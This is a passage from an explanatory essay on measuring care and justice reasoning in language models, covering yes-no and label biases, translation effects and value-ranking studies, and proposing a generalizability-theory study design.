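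Huang concludes that ordinary yes-no tests do not reveal Luna's preference for affirming. But "yes" is also an affirmative answer, so a general preference for affirming should raise the word effect, which is about zero for Luna. Either a bias against the word "yes" cancels out this preference, or the preference appears only when a symbol stands for the answer. When Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, Luna barely favoured either (0.02), which makes the second explanation more likely.

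Luna's result also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. For three models, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", so that "yes" meant serving the greater good in one version and keeping the rule in the other. Luna's verdict effect fell from 0.42 to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and its word effect changed from −0.03 to −0.29. For Haiku and Sonnet 4.5, the tendency to answer "no" became stronger.

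Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 still answered "no" almost everywhere when the two questions were rewritten to propose opposite courses of action. Answering "no" to both of the original questions could be honest, since a person may neither approve of a theft nor oppose it, but that is harder to argue for the rewritten pair. Huang adds that most of the tendency to answer "no" disappears when arbitrary labels replace the words "yes" and "no".

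Reasoning before answering often reduced the bias. Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. But GPT-5.4 mini's bias grew from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 with a little reasoning and 0.11 with a lot.

Language models sometimes answer the same prompt differently. When Huang resent identical prompts days or weeks later, Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 repeated 97.5% and 98.8% of their answers, but Luna repeated only 85.6%. If a researcher reworded Luna's prompts and 14% of its answers changed, the new wording might have had no effect.

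### Close decisions

Wording matters most when a model has no strong view. To show this, Huang needed a measure of each model's view that didn't use yes or no, so he had the models rate how acceptable each course was on numerical scales. The difference between the two ratings gives a stance, θ, from −1 to 1. He then fitted this equation to the yes-no answers:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The value m measures how far the wording shifts the model's effective stance, and s measures how gradually its answers change from one course of action to the other.

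For Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, m is about −0.42 and s is about 0.38. When its ratings on a dilemma are tied, the equation predicts a 25% chance that it will choose the greater-good course if that requires answering "yes" and a 75% chance if it requires answering "no". When θ is 0.7, the chances are 68% and 95%. The wording has the same underlying effect in both cases, but the gap between the two chances falls from 50 percentage points to 27.

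A set of easy dilemmas can therefore make a model seem unaffected by wording. Gemini 3 Flash's effects in the table are small, but only three of the dilemmas were close for it. GPT-5.4 mini's small word effect is more convincing because 17 of its 18 dilemmas were close.

The ratings also bear on omission bias, because five of the themes in the 18 dilemmas appear in both an action and an omission version. If inaction serves the greater good in the omission versions, omission bias should make serving the greater good more acceptable there. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning level showed this pattern for the dilemmas about assisted suicide and an endowment, with average differences of about 0.21 and 0.58. For the dilemmas about medicine and a ransom, the average difference was close to zero. The models' ratings therefore don't favor inaction uniformly. Switching between action and omission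 also changes a dilemma's content, since whether a person acts is a fact about the case, and many people think it matters morally.

### Decisions in the model's own words

Huang also asked models for their decision without giving them options. Two model judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then recorded which course the model chose in each answer, or that it chose neither. Both judges found the same clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers. They never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer, and their kappa was 0.985. Swapping the order of the judges' options or replacing the options' labels didn't reverse any decisions.

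Huang himself coded 120 answers, chosen for their difficulty, without seeing the judges' codes. He agreed with the Anthropic judge on 88% and with the OpenAI judge on 78%, and nearly all the disagreements were about whether the model had made a decision. The median correlation across dilemmas between the free-text decisions and the numerical ratings was 0.87.

This is good evidence that models have leanings that a yes-no format can hide. We can learn little from it about whether model judges can code care and justice. Powdthavee's judges agreed much less when they classified styles of reasoning, which is harder than telling whether someone chose to pay a ransom.

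Yes-no bias could still affect the reasons that coders read. If a model answers "no" to both "approve" and "oppose" and then has to explain each answer, it will be defending opposite courses of action, so its two explanations are likely to contain different considerations. Huang didn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason to ask for a model's reasons before its answer, or without a yes-no question.

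### Labels in the self-driving car dilemmas

The same problem can make a model appear to have moral preferences that it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Takemoto that gave models scenarios modelled on the Moral Machine experiment. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which kill different people. From many of these choices, Takemoto calculated how strongly each model favoured, for example, the young over the old or pedestrians over passengers.

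Oh and Demberg first repeated the procedure with Llama 2 7B and 50,000 scenarios, and got practically the same preferences as Takemoto. They then changed "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the model's choices. Swapping the labels between the two scenarios also made a notable difference.

Oh and Demberg also found that the victims' characteristics weren't evenly distributed between the two labels. Suppose a model picks "Case 1" 60% of the time regardless of who dies, and Case 1 spares the younger group in 70% of the scenarios. The model will then spare the young 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), which looks like a slight preference for youth. If each case spares the young equally often, the figure is 50%. When they generated a balanced set of scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several characteristics and seemed to choose at random.

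Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". Their conclusion is convincing for claims that rest on one set of labels or on unbalanced scenarios. The weakness isn't limited to older models, since Opus 5 without reasoning chose "B" over "A" about 66% of the time in Huang's tests, whatever the letters stood for. But Huang's free-text results are evidence against the broader conclusion that such models have no moral leanings to measure. Oh and Demberg themselves found that models remained accurate under different prompts when a scenario posed no dilemma, which is consistent with wording mattering most in close decisions.

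### The same dilemma in six languages

Translation changes the wording of a dilemma but is meant to preserve its facts. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 openly available models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They machine-translated two English collections of moral problems and one Chinese collection, and also used a fourth, UniMoral, for which people had given their own judgments in each of the six languages.

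They measured how well the models' choices matched human judgments with a weighted F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for UniMoral:

| Language | F1 score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

English also did best on both English collections. On the Chinese collection, Russian did best, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Farid and colleagues conclude that models judge differently in different languages, and that neither translation nor the origin of the human judgments can fully explain the differences.

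The UniMoral scores are weaker evidence of a language effect than they seem, because the human judgments also differ between languages. If Hindi and English speakers disagreed about three dilemmas in ten, a model that matched every English judgment and gave the same answers in Hindi would match only seven of the ten Hindi judgments. To measure the effect of language on a model, we need to know how often its answer to the same dilemma changes between languages.

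The Hindi score is also suspiciously low. With two possible answers, each correct half the time, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33. A tendency to repeat one answer in Hindi, much like Sonnet 4.5's tendency to answer "no", could produce the score without any difference in moral outlook.

### Care ethics in the explanations

Farid and colleagues also studied one model's reasons, which are more relevant to orientation. They had Llama-3.3-70B score how much each of Qwen-3.5-27B's explanations drew on ten ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism, deontology and care ethics.

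Utilitarianism came first in five languages, with 38% to 56% of the total. Hindi was the exception, with deontology first at 38%. Care ethics was a steady secondary theme across languages and had considerable weight in Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning varies less between languages than their verdicts do.

This result is important if the coding is reliable. An expert checked 40 explanations, half in English and half in Hindi. On average, the judge's framework scores differed from the expert's by 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. These errors are large relative to the scores if the ten scores sum to 1, because the average score is then only 0.10. Suppose the expert gives three frameworks 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rest nothing. A judge that gave every framework 0.1, without reading the explanation, would also be wrong by 0.14 on average. Hindi was the only language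 that stood out, and the coding was less accurate there than in English.

The scores also don't measure the share of considerations that reflect care, because the judge scored each explanation as a whole. Nor does any single framework correspond to justice as Lyons defined it, since some of what she coded as justice would fall under deontology and some under social contract theory. The Hindi explanations were also shorter, so they had room for fewer considerations.

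Farid and colleagues also tested whether moral words in a dilemma predicted the models' verdicts. Across 264,897 decisions on translated dilemmas, words associated with Care predicted that a model would call an action permissible in four of the six languages. On UniMoral, they instead used the values of the people who had judged the dilemmas as predictors, and Care did not predict the models' choices in any language. The two analyses measure different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Both use Care as a moral foundation to explain choices, so neither shows how often a model gives care reasons.

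### Whether a translation keeps the facts

Farid and colleagues checked their translations and report that these largely preserve the original meaning, but even an accurate translation can add facts. Hindi, for example, has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, so a translator has to choose one for the English "uncle". Spanish and Hindi also have familiar and formal words for "you". A translator who uses the familiar form when one character asks another for help slightly changes their relationship, because the two sound closer than they did in English.

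Translating a dilemma can change its associations without changing the facts. "She could report him to the police" describes the same option in Russian and in Spanish, but readers may imagine different police forces and different consequences for the man. A model trained on Russian and Spanish texts may also associate the sentence with different consequences in each language. If its answers differ for that reason, it is filling gaps in the story differently, as some of Gilligan's respondents did with the Heinz dilemma.

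The words used as answer labels can also affect a model's choices. Huang kept the dilemmas in English and used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, sometimes with their meanings reversed. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning chose the word for no about 64% of the time, compared with 54% for "B" when the labels were letters. If a study translated both the dilemmas and the answer options, such an effect could look like a difference between Chinese and English moral judgment.

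Translating a dilemma is meant to change only its wording, but it also changes the associations the words carry. If a model gives the same reasons across languages despite both changes, that is fairly strong evidence of stability. If its reasons differ, the cause could be the wording, an added fact or the answer format.

### Telling a model which outlook to use

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) instead tells models to reason from ten different moral perspectives. This instruction changes the task but not the facts of the dilemma. A model asked "What should Heinz do?" has to make a judgment, but if the question adds "according to a utilitarian", it has to apply somebody else's theory.

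If a model gives mostly care reasons after an instruction to reason from care, it has understood and followed the instruction. Similarly, a lawyer can argue for the defence in one case and the prosecution in another, and we can't infer her own opinion from either speech. Large differences between the ten perspectives therefore don't show that a model lacks an orientation. If the differences were small, the model might have a strong default, or it might be bad at following instructions.

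Like the teenagers who switched orientation on request, a model that can use both may still prefer one. A researcher could check by asking it to answer once from care and once from justice, then choose the more defensible answer. That choice would be better evidence of an orientation than either answer alone, although it could also depend on which perspective came first.

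## A test that separates wording effects from a stable orientation

To separate the effect of wording from respondents' sensitivity to differences between stories, a study has to give the same respondents several stories, each in several wordings, and coders have to sort their reasons into care and justice. Varying only the stories or only the wording would measure just one of the two. None of the studies described so far did all of this. The design below would work with people or language models, although the repetition is much easier with models.

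### Writing the stories

The researcher starts with about a dozen conflicts, some of which invite care reasons, some justice reasons and some a fairly even mixture. The researcher then writes versions of each conflict that vary the relationship between the people involved. For example, a tenant who can't pay the rent might be the landlord's cousin, his friend or a stranger.

Every variant also comes in several wordings. One might open with the person who could get hurt, and another with the rule or agreement at stake. The researcher should reword every story in the same ways, so the results can show whether opening with the person who could get hurt raises the care share in general or only in one story. Twelve conflicts, each with three relationships and four wordings per relationship, make 144 prompts.

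The wordings have to give readers the same picture of the facts, including the facts readers fill in for themselves. To check this, the researcher can give a separate group of readers one version each and ask about things the story leaves out, such as whether the landlord needs the money. If readers of one version picture a struggling widower and readers of another picture a property company, the researcher should state the missing fact in every version.

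The question should be open-ended, so that the respondent explains what the moral problem is, what the person in the story should do, and why. This avoids the yes-no bias that Huang measured and gives the coder an account of the problem as well as reasons for the decision.

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so each prompt needs repeating. If a model's long-run care share for a prompt is 55 and each answer contains ten independent considerations, the care share of a single answer will typically miss 55 by about 16 points. With 10 runs per wording, a gap of up to 14 points between two wordings could easily be chance. With 30 runs, a gap of up to about 8 points could be. Human participants would remember a story they had already read, so each would get only one wording of each story, and the researcher would rotate the wordings among them.

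### Coding without knowing the condition

Coders should receive the answers in random order, without the prompts. This mostly hides the wording of the dilemma but not the relationship, because an answer about a cousin usually mentions the cousin. A coder who expects more care reasoning within families may therefore see it where it is absent. To measure this effect, the researcher can replace "my cousin" with "the tenant" in some answers and have other coders score the altered text. If the care share drops even for answers that never used the relationship as a reason, the coders were responding to the word "cousin".

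At least two coders should independently score a large share of the answers. The researcher should then report kappa (agreement corrected for chance) for each story separately, because in a combined figure, high agreement on one story can hide low agreement on another. With 144 prompts and 30 runs, each model writes 4,320 answers, so a model judge would probably have to do most of the coding. People should check a random sample of its coding from every story and every wording.

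### Deciding in advance which shifts are justified

Almost any shift can look reasonable once somebody has seen it. The researcher should therefore write down before collecting answers which changes in the care share would be justified. For the story about the tenant, the list might look like this:

| Change to the story | Shift accepted in advance |
|---|---|
| The tenant is the landlord's cousin, not a stranger | Care share may rise |
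| The landlord manages the flat for a charity with a waiting list | Care share may fall |
| The story opens with the lease, not with the tenant | None |
| The tenant's name changes | None |

People with different moral views should help write the list. A strict impartialist, for example, would object to the first row. The researcher can mark that change as disputed and report results separately for disputed and undisputed changes.

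A claim that wording has no effect also needs a numerical threshold. If two wordings differ by 4 points and the margin of error is 8, the true difference could be anywhere from −4 to 12, so the study hasn't shown that the effect is negligible. The researcher might decide in advance to call a wording effect negligible only if the whole range lies within 10 points of zero.

### Two invented models with the same average

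This invented example uses three stories, each with two wordings. In the first, a woman must decide whether her forgetful father can keep living alone. He promised to move if he ever left the stove on, and he has now left it on. In the second, a student asks an examiner to accept a late paper. The third is about the tenant. Wording 1 opens with the person who might get hurt, and wording 2 opens with the promise, deadline or lease. The figures are care shares averaged over many runs.

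| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Story mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, father | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Model A, late paper | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Model A, tenant | 55 | 57 | 56 |
| Model A, wording mean | 55.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| Model B, father | 75 | 35 | 55 |
| Model B, late paper | 72 | 38 | 55 |
| Model B, tenant | 76 | 36 | 56 |
| Model B, wording mean | 74.3 | 36.3 | 55.3 |

Both models have an average care share of 55.3, so they would look equally caring in a study that reported only that figure. But A's mean ranges from 32 to 78 across stories and varies by less than a point across wordings. B's mean varies by no more than a point across stories and by 38 points across wordings.

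A study that used only wording 1 would be even more misleading. B would score 75, 72 and 76 and appear to have a steady care orientation, while A, with scores of 80, 30 and 55, would look erratic. With only wording 2, B would look just as steady, but oriented towards justice.

We can quantify the contrast by measuring how much of each model's variation comes from the stories and how much from the wordings. The squared distances of A's six scores from 55.3 add up to 2,135. If we replace each score with its story mean, the sum is 2,117, so differences between stories account for 99% of A's variation. Using the wording means instead gives less than 1. For B, the total is 2,179, of which stories account for about 1 and wordings for 2,166, or 99%.

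### Dividing the variance among many respondents

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, extends this calculation to many respondents. It estimates how much each condition of a test contributes to differences in scores. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), teaching slides from an American measurement society, divides the work into two steps. A G study estimates the sources of variation, and a D study uses those estimates to predict how reliable a test with a given number of questions or raters would be.

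For respondents (r), stories (s) and wordings (w), the variance of a single care share X is

σ²(X) = σ²(r) + σ²(s) + σ²(w) + σ²(rs) + σ²(rw) + σ²(sw) + σ²(rsw) + σ²(run) + σ²(coder)

The terms with more than one letter are interactions. The last two terms are the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt and the disagreement between coders about the same answer. This version of the formula assumes coder errors are random. If one coder is generally more likely to see care in an answer, the formula needs more terms for coders.

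| Term | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|
| σ²(r) | Some respondents give more care reasons than others across the board |
| σ²(s) | Some stories draw more care reasons from everyone |
| σ²(w) | One wording draws more care reasons from everyone |
| σ²(rs) | Respondents differ in which stories draw care reasons from them |
| σ²(rw) | Respondents differ in how the wording affects them |
| σ²(sw) | The wording matters more in some stories than in others |
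| σ²(rsw) | Particular respondents react to particular wordings of particular stories |

If we analyse models A and B together, the difference between respondents is zero because their averages are the same. Stories, wordings, the interaction between story and respondent, and the interaction between wording and respondent each account for about a quarter of the total squared distance. The interactions are large because only A reacts to the stories and only B to the wordings. Two models are far too few to estimate variances in general, but the example shows why a researcher can't look only at the difference between respondents.

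The theory also defines two kinds of error, one for whether respondents keep the same rank and one for whether they keep the same score. If we only want to rank respondents, the error terms are the interactions that include the respondent, plus runs and coders. If we want to know a respondent's actual care share, every term except σ²(r) counts as error.

A D study can show whether to spend money on more coders or more stories. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* analyses a test in which raters scored people's work on several tasks. The variance between people was .298, but the variance from the interaction between people and tasks was .493. Differences between raters were close to zero. The reliability of the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be .73 with five tasks and three raters, and .82 with ten tasks and one rater, which requires ten ratings per person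 instead of fifteen.

Studies of moral orientation show a similar need for more dilemmas. For the Oregon interviews, we estimated an average correlation of .36 between a student's scores on different dilemmas, which is the reliability of a ranking based on one dilemma. At that level, reaching a reliability of .80 would take seven or eight dilemmas. With the estimate of .09 from Wark's second study, it would take about 40. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that two to six dilemmas, the usual number in this research, can't rank people well.

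### Whether changing with the story is a fault

The standard calculation treats the interaction between respondents and stories as error. That is open to question for moral orientation, because someone who reasons from care is supposed to attend to the particular situation.

Flanagan and Jackson's argument about types of problem supports this view. Gilligan had suggested that people can see any moral problem in terms of either care or justice. In *Justice, Care, and Gender* (1987), Flanagan and Jackson reply that even if she is right, one way of seeing a problem may be better than the other. The moral reason is that the two ways of treating relations between parents and children, for example, lead to different kinds of world, and one may be better to live in. The psychological reason is that people find it hard to extend fellow feeling indefinitely, as Hume observed, so it makes sense to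 teach them principles for dealing with strangers.

Model A's drop from 78 to 32 could be the kind of shift that such teaching is meant to produce. Flanagan and Jackson add that in some cases nothing favours one way of seeing the problem over the other. In those cases, a person's preferred way may be the most defensible simply because it is habitual and so takes less effort. If so, evenly balanced stories are the best place to look for a default orientation, because the problem itself has the least influence on the answer.

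Although a shift can be justified, A may not have shifted for a good reason. It might produce more justice reasons whenever the word "examiner" appears. The researcher could test this with a story in which an examiner has to comfort a distressed colleague.

### Orientation as a pattern of responses

Personality psychologists faced the same problem. They had long looked for people who were more aggressive or conscientious, for example, than others in every situation, but the correlations between people's behavior in different situations were usually low. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, proposed that part of what is stable about a person is a pattern of the form "if A, then she does X, but if B, then she does Y".

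Much of their evidence came from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the child behaved when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time-out. For each situation, the researchers calculated how far each child's behavior was above or below the average for all the children, which removed the general effect of the situation. They then compared each child's pattern across two separate sets of encounters.

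If the remaining variation had been noise, the average correlation between the two patterns would have been zero. It was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. One child was much more verbally aggressive than others when warned by an adult, but less so than others when another child made a friendly approach. A second child showed nearly the opposite pattern.

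These correlations support the idea of stable patterns, but they are modest, and the weakest is for prosocial talk, the behaviour closest to care. They are also better evidence about the group than about any one child, because with only five situations, a single child's correlation would have to reach about .88 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

For moral orientation, the method implies first subtracting the average care share for each story. Suppose the average model scored 70 on the father, 40 on the late paper and 50 on the tenant. Model A's differences from these averages would then be +8, −8 and +6. Most of the variation in its scores across stories would be typical of all models, and only these differences would be distinctive. Wark's third study has nearly the right data for people, because each student described two prosocial and two antisocial conflicts. A researcher could check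 whether students whose care share rose unusually far from the first antisocial conflict to the first prosocial one also showed an unusually large rise in the second pair.

### Patterns that could fit anything

One objection is that people can find a pattern in any set of scores. If A had scored 32 on the father dilemma and 78 on the late paper dilemma, someone could say that it gives care reasons to people who have no family to turn to. An account that would have fitted either result doesn't explain the scores A received.

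A proposed pattern has to predict new cases. Mischel and Shoda partly tested this by comparing patterns from separate sets of encounters, but the types of situation stayed the same. With model A, a researcher could propose that the care share is high when the decider looks after the other person, and low when the decider holds an office with duties to many people. The care share should then be high for a story about a foster parent and low for one about a tax inspector. The researcher could predict which orientation will predominate in each of ten new stories. Random guessing would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time.

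Doing better than guessing is too easy a standard, though. If nearly all models give care reasons about foster parents and justice reasons about tax inspectors, the average model's scores would also predict A's answers. To show that A has an orientation of its own, the proposal has to predict A's answers better than that average does.

Model B shows that predictable answers aren't enough to establish a moral orientation either. B favors care when the story opens with the person who might get hurt and justice when it opens with the rule. That pattern would probably predict B's answers to new stories better than any account could predict A's. By Mischel and Shoda's standard, B may have a disposition, but it has no moral reason for the shift, since the order of the sentences doesn't change what anyone owes the tenant. The list of justified shifts therefore has to come first. Without it, a study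 could show that a respondent is predictable but not that the predictable part is a moral orientation.

### Testing whether models rank moral values

Two existing proposals cover parts of this design. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices are transitive. If a model judges cruelty worse than cheating and cheating worse than disloyalty, it should also judge cruelty worse than disloyalty. If it doesn't, no ranking of the three can explain its choices.

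The researchers used seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each prompt described two violations in a sentence each and asked which was morally worse. The prompts covered all 21 pairs of principles in both orders, using six sets of violations that ranged from more to less severe. Across five models, this made 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers read the probability a model gave to answering "1" or "2", so they didn't need repeated runs.

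| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits at least half of the probability on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking fits at least 90% of the probability on every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of several rankings fits the probabilities | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most sets showed weak or unstable orderings. But 36 transitive results out of 60 is far more than random choices would produce. Of the roughly 2.1 million ways to decide the 21 pairs, only 5,040 are transitive, or 0.24%. The models' choices clearly have structure, although it needn't be moral. A model that always picked whichever situation came first would also produce a transitive ordering if the prompts listed the principles in a fixed order.

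Reversing the order of the two situations tests the effect of framing directly, because nothing else changes. The ranking or the violations of transitivity changed in 26 of the 30 comparisons. That count includes both small and large changes. In one set, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, which were adjacent in its ranking. In another set, Grok's ranking almost reversed.

The large reversals need checking. Llama 4, Gemini and Grok had rankings in both orders in five cases, and reversing the order flipped at least 17 of the 21 comparisons in each. A comparison flips when a model gives the same number in both orders, even though the number now stands for the other situation. A strong preference for one position would cause this, but it would yield a sensible ranking in the original order only if the worse violation usually appeared in that position. Alternatively, the analysis may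 not have switched the labels back for these models. The researchers have published the probabilities, so others can check both explanations.

Averaging each model's choices over all the sets and both orders also changed the results. Four of the five models then fitted a single ranking, with physical care worst and loyalty least bad. The researchers write that these averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones, but their results include GPT-5.2's averaged ranking in one of its six sets, in both orders. The claim holds for the other three models, whose averaged rankings match none of their individual rankings, much as 55.3 matches none of model B's answers.

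The main limitation for studying care and justice is that the models gave no reasons for their rankings, so a model's ranking could stay the same while its orientation changed. The models also answered with reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply when a model reasons before answering.

The principles don't match the two orientations either. Five of the six violations of physical care involve cruelty to animals, and none involves someone the respondent has a relationship with. Emotional care came fifth or sixth out of seven in the averaged rankings, so whether these models put care first depends on which kind of care we mean. Fairness covers only preferential treatment, while some of what Lyons coded as justice would fall under liberty or authority.

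### Reasonableness instead of a correct answer

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence and found that 75% compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, such as the majority view of paid annotators. They object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. Combining many people's judgments doesn't solve this, because different methods of combining them give different answers, and the combined judgments can be inconsistent even if each person's judgments are consistent.

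They propose four marks of a reasonable agent in place of a correct answer. Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it is consistent across morally similar situations, and its mistakes are reasonable. They value these qualities for letting people predict and trust the agent. In their survey, 41% of the papers tested consistency and 15% tested whether verdicts were reasonable. None tested whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict.

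This proposal suits the study of orientation better than scoring against a correct answer, because no story has a correct share of care reasoning. It would also count against model B, provided the researcher checks whether the model's reasons are consistent, as well as its verdicts.

People who reason from care and people who reason from justice can disagree about which cases are "morally similar". Someone reasoning from care may think that a cousin who can't pay the rent is a different case from a stranger who can't, while an impartialist will think the two are the same. The standard of consistency therefore depends on part of what the researcher wants to measure. Snoswell and colleagues don't say how to settle such cases. A test of orientation would have to use changes that both sides accept as irrelevant, such as the order of the sentences.

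In their survey, they found that almost all the papers gave models short stories in which somebody had already picked out the morally important facts, and they compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. The design above has the same weakness. Its story about a tenant, a lease and a new baby shows the respondent what to notice, whereas Gilligan's claim was partly about what people notice without help. A researcher could add a few cases in which the respondent reads a month of the landlord's emails, most of them about boilers and parking, and then says whether anything in them raises a moral problem.
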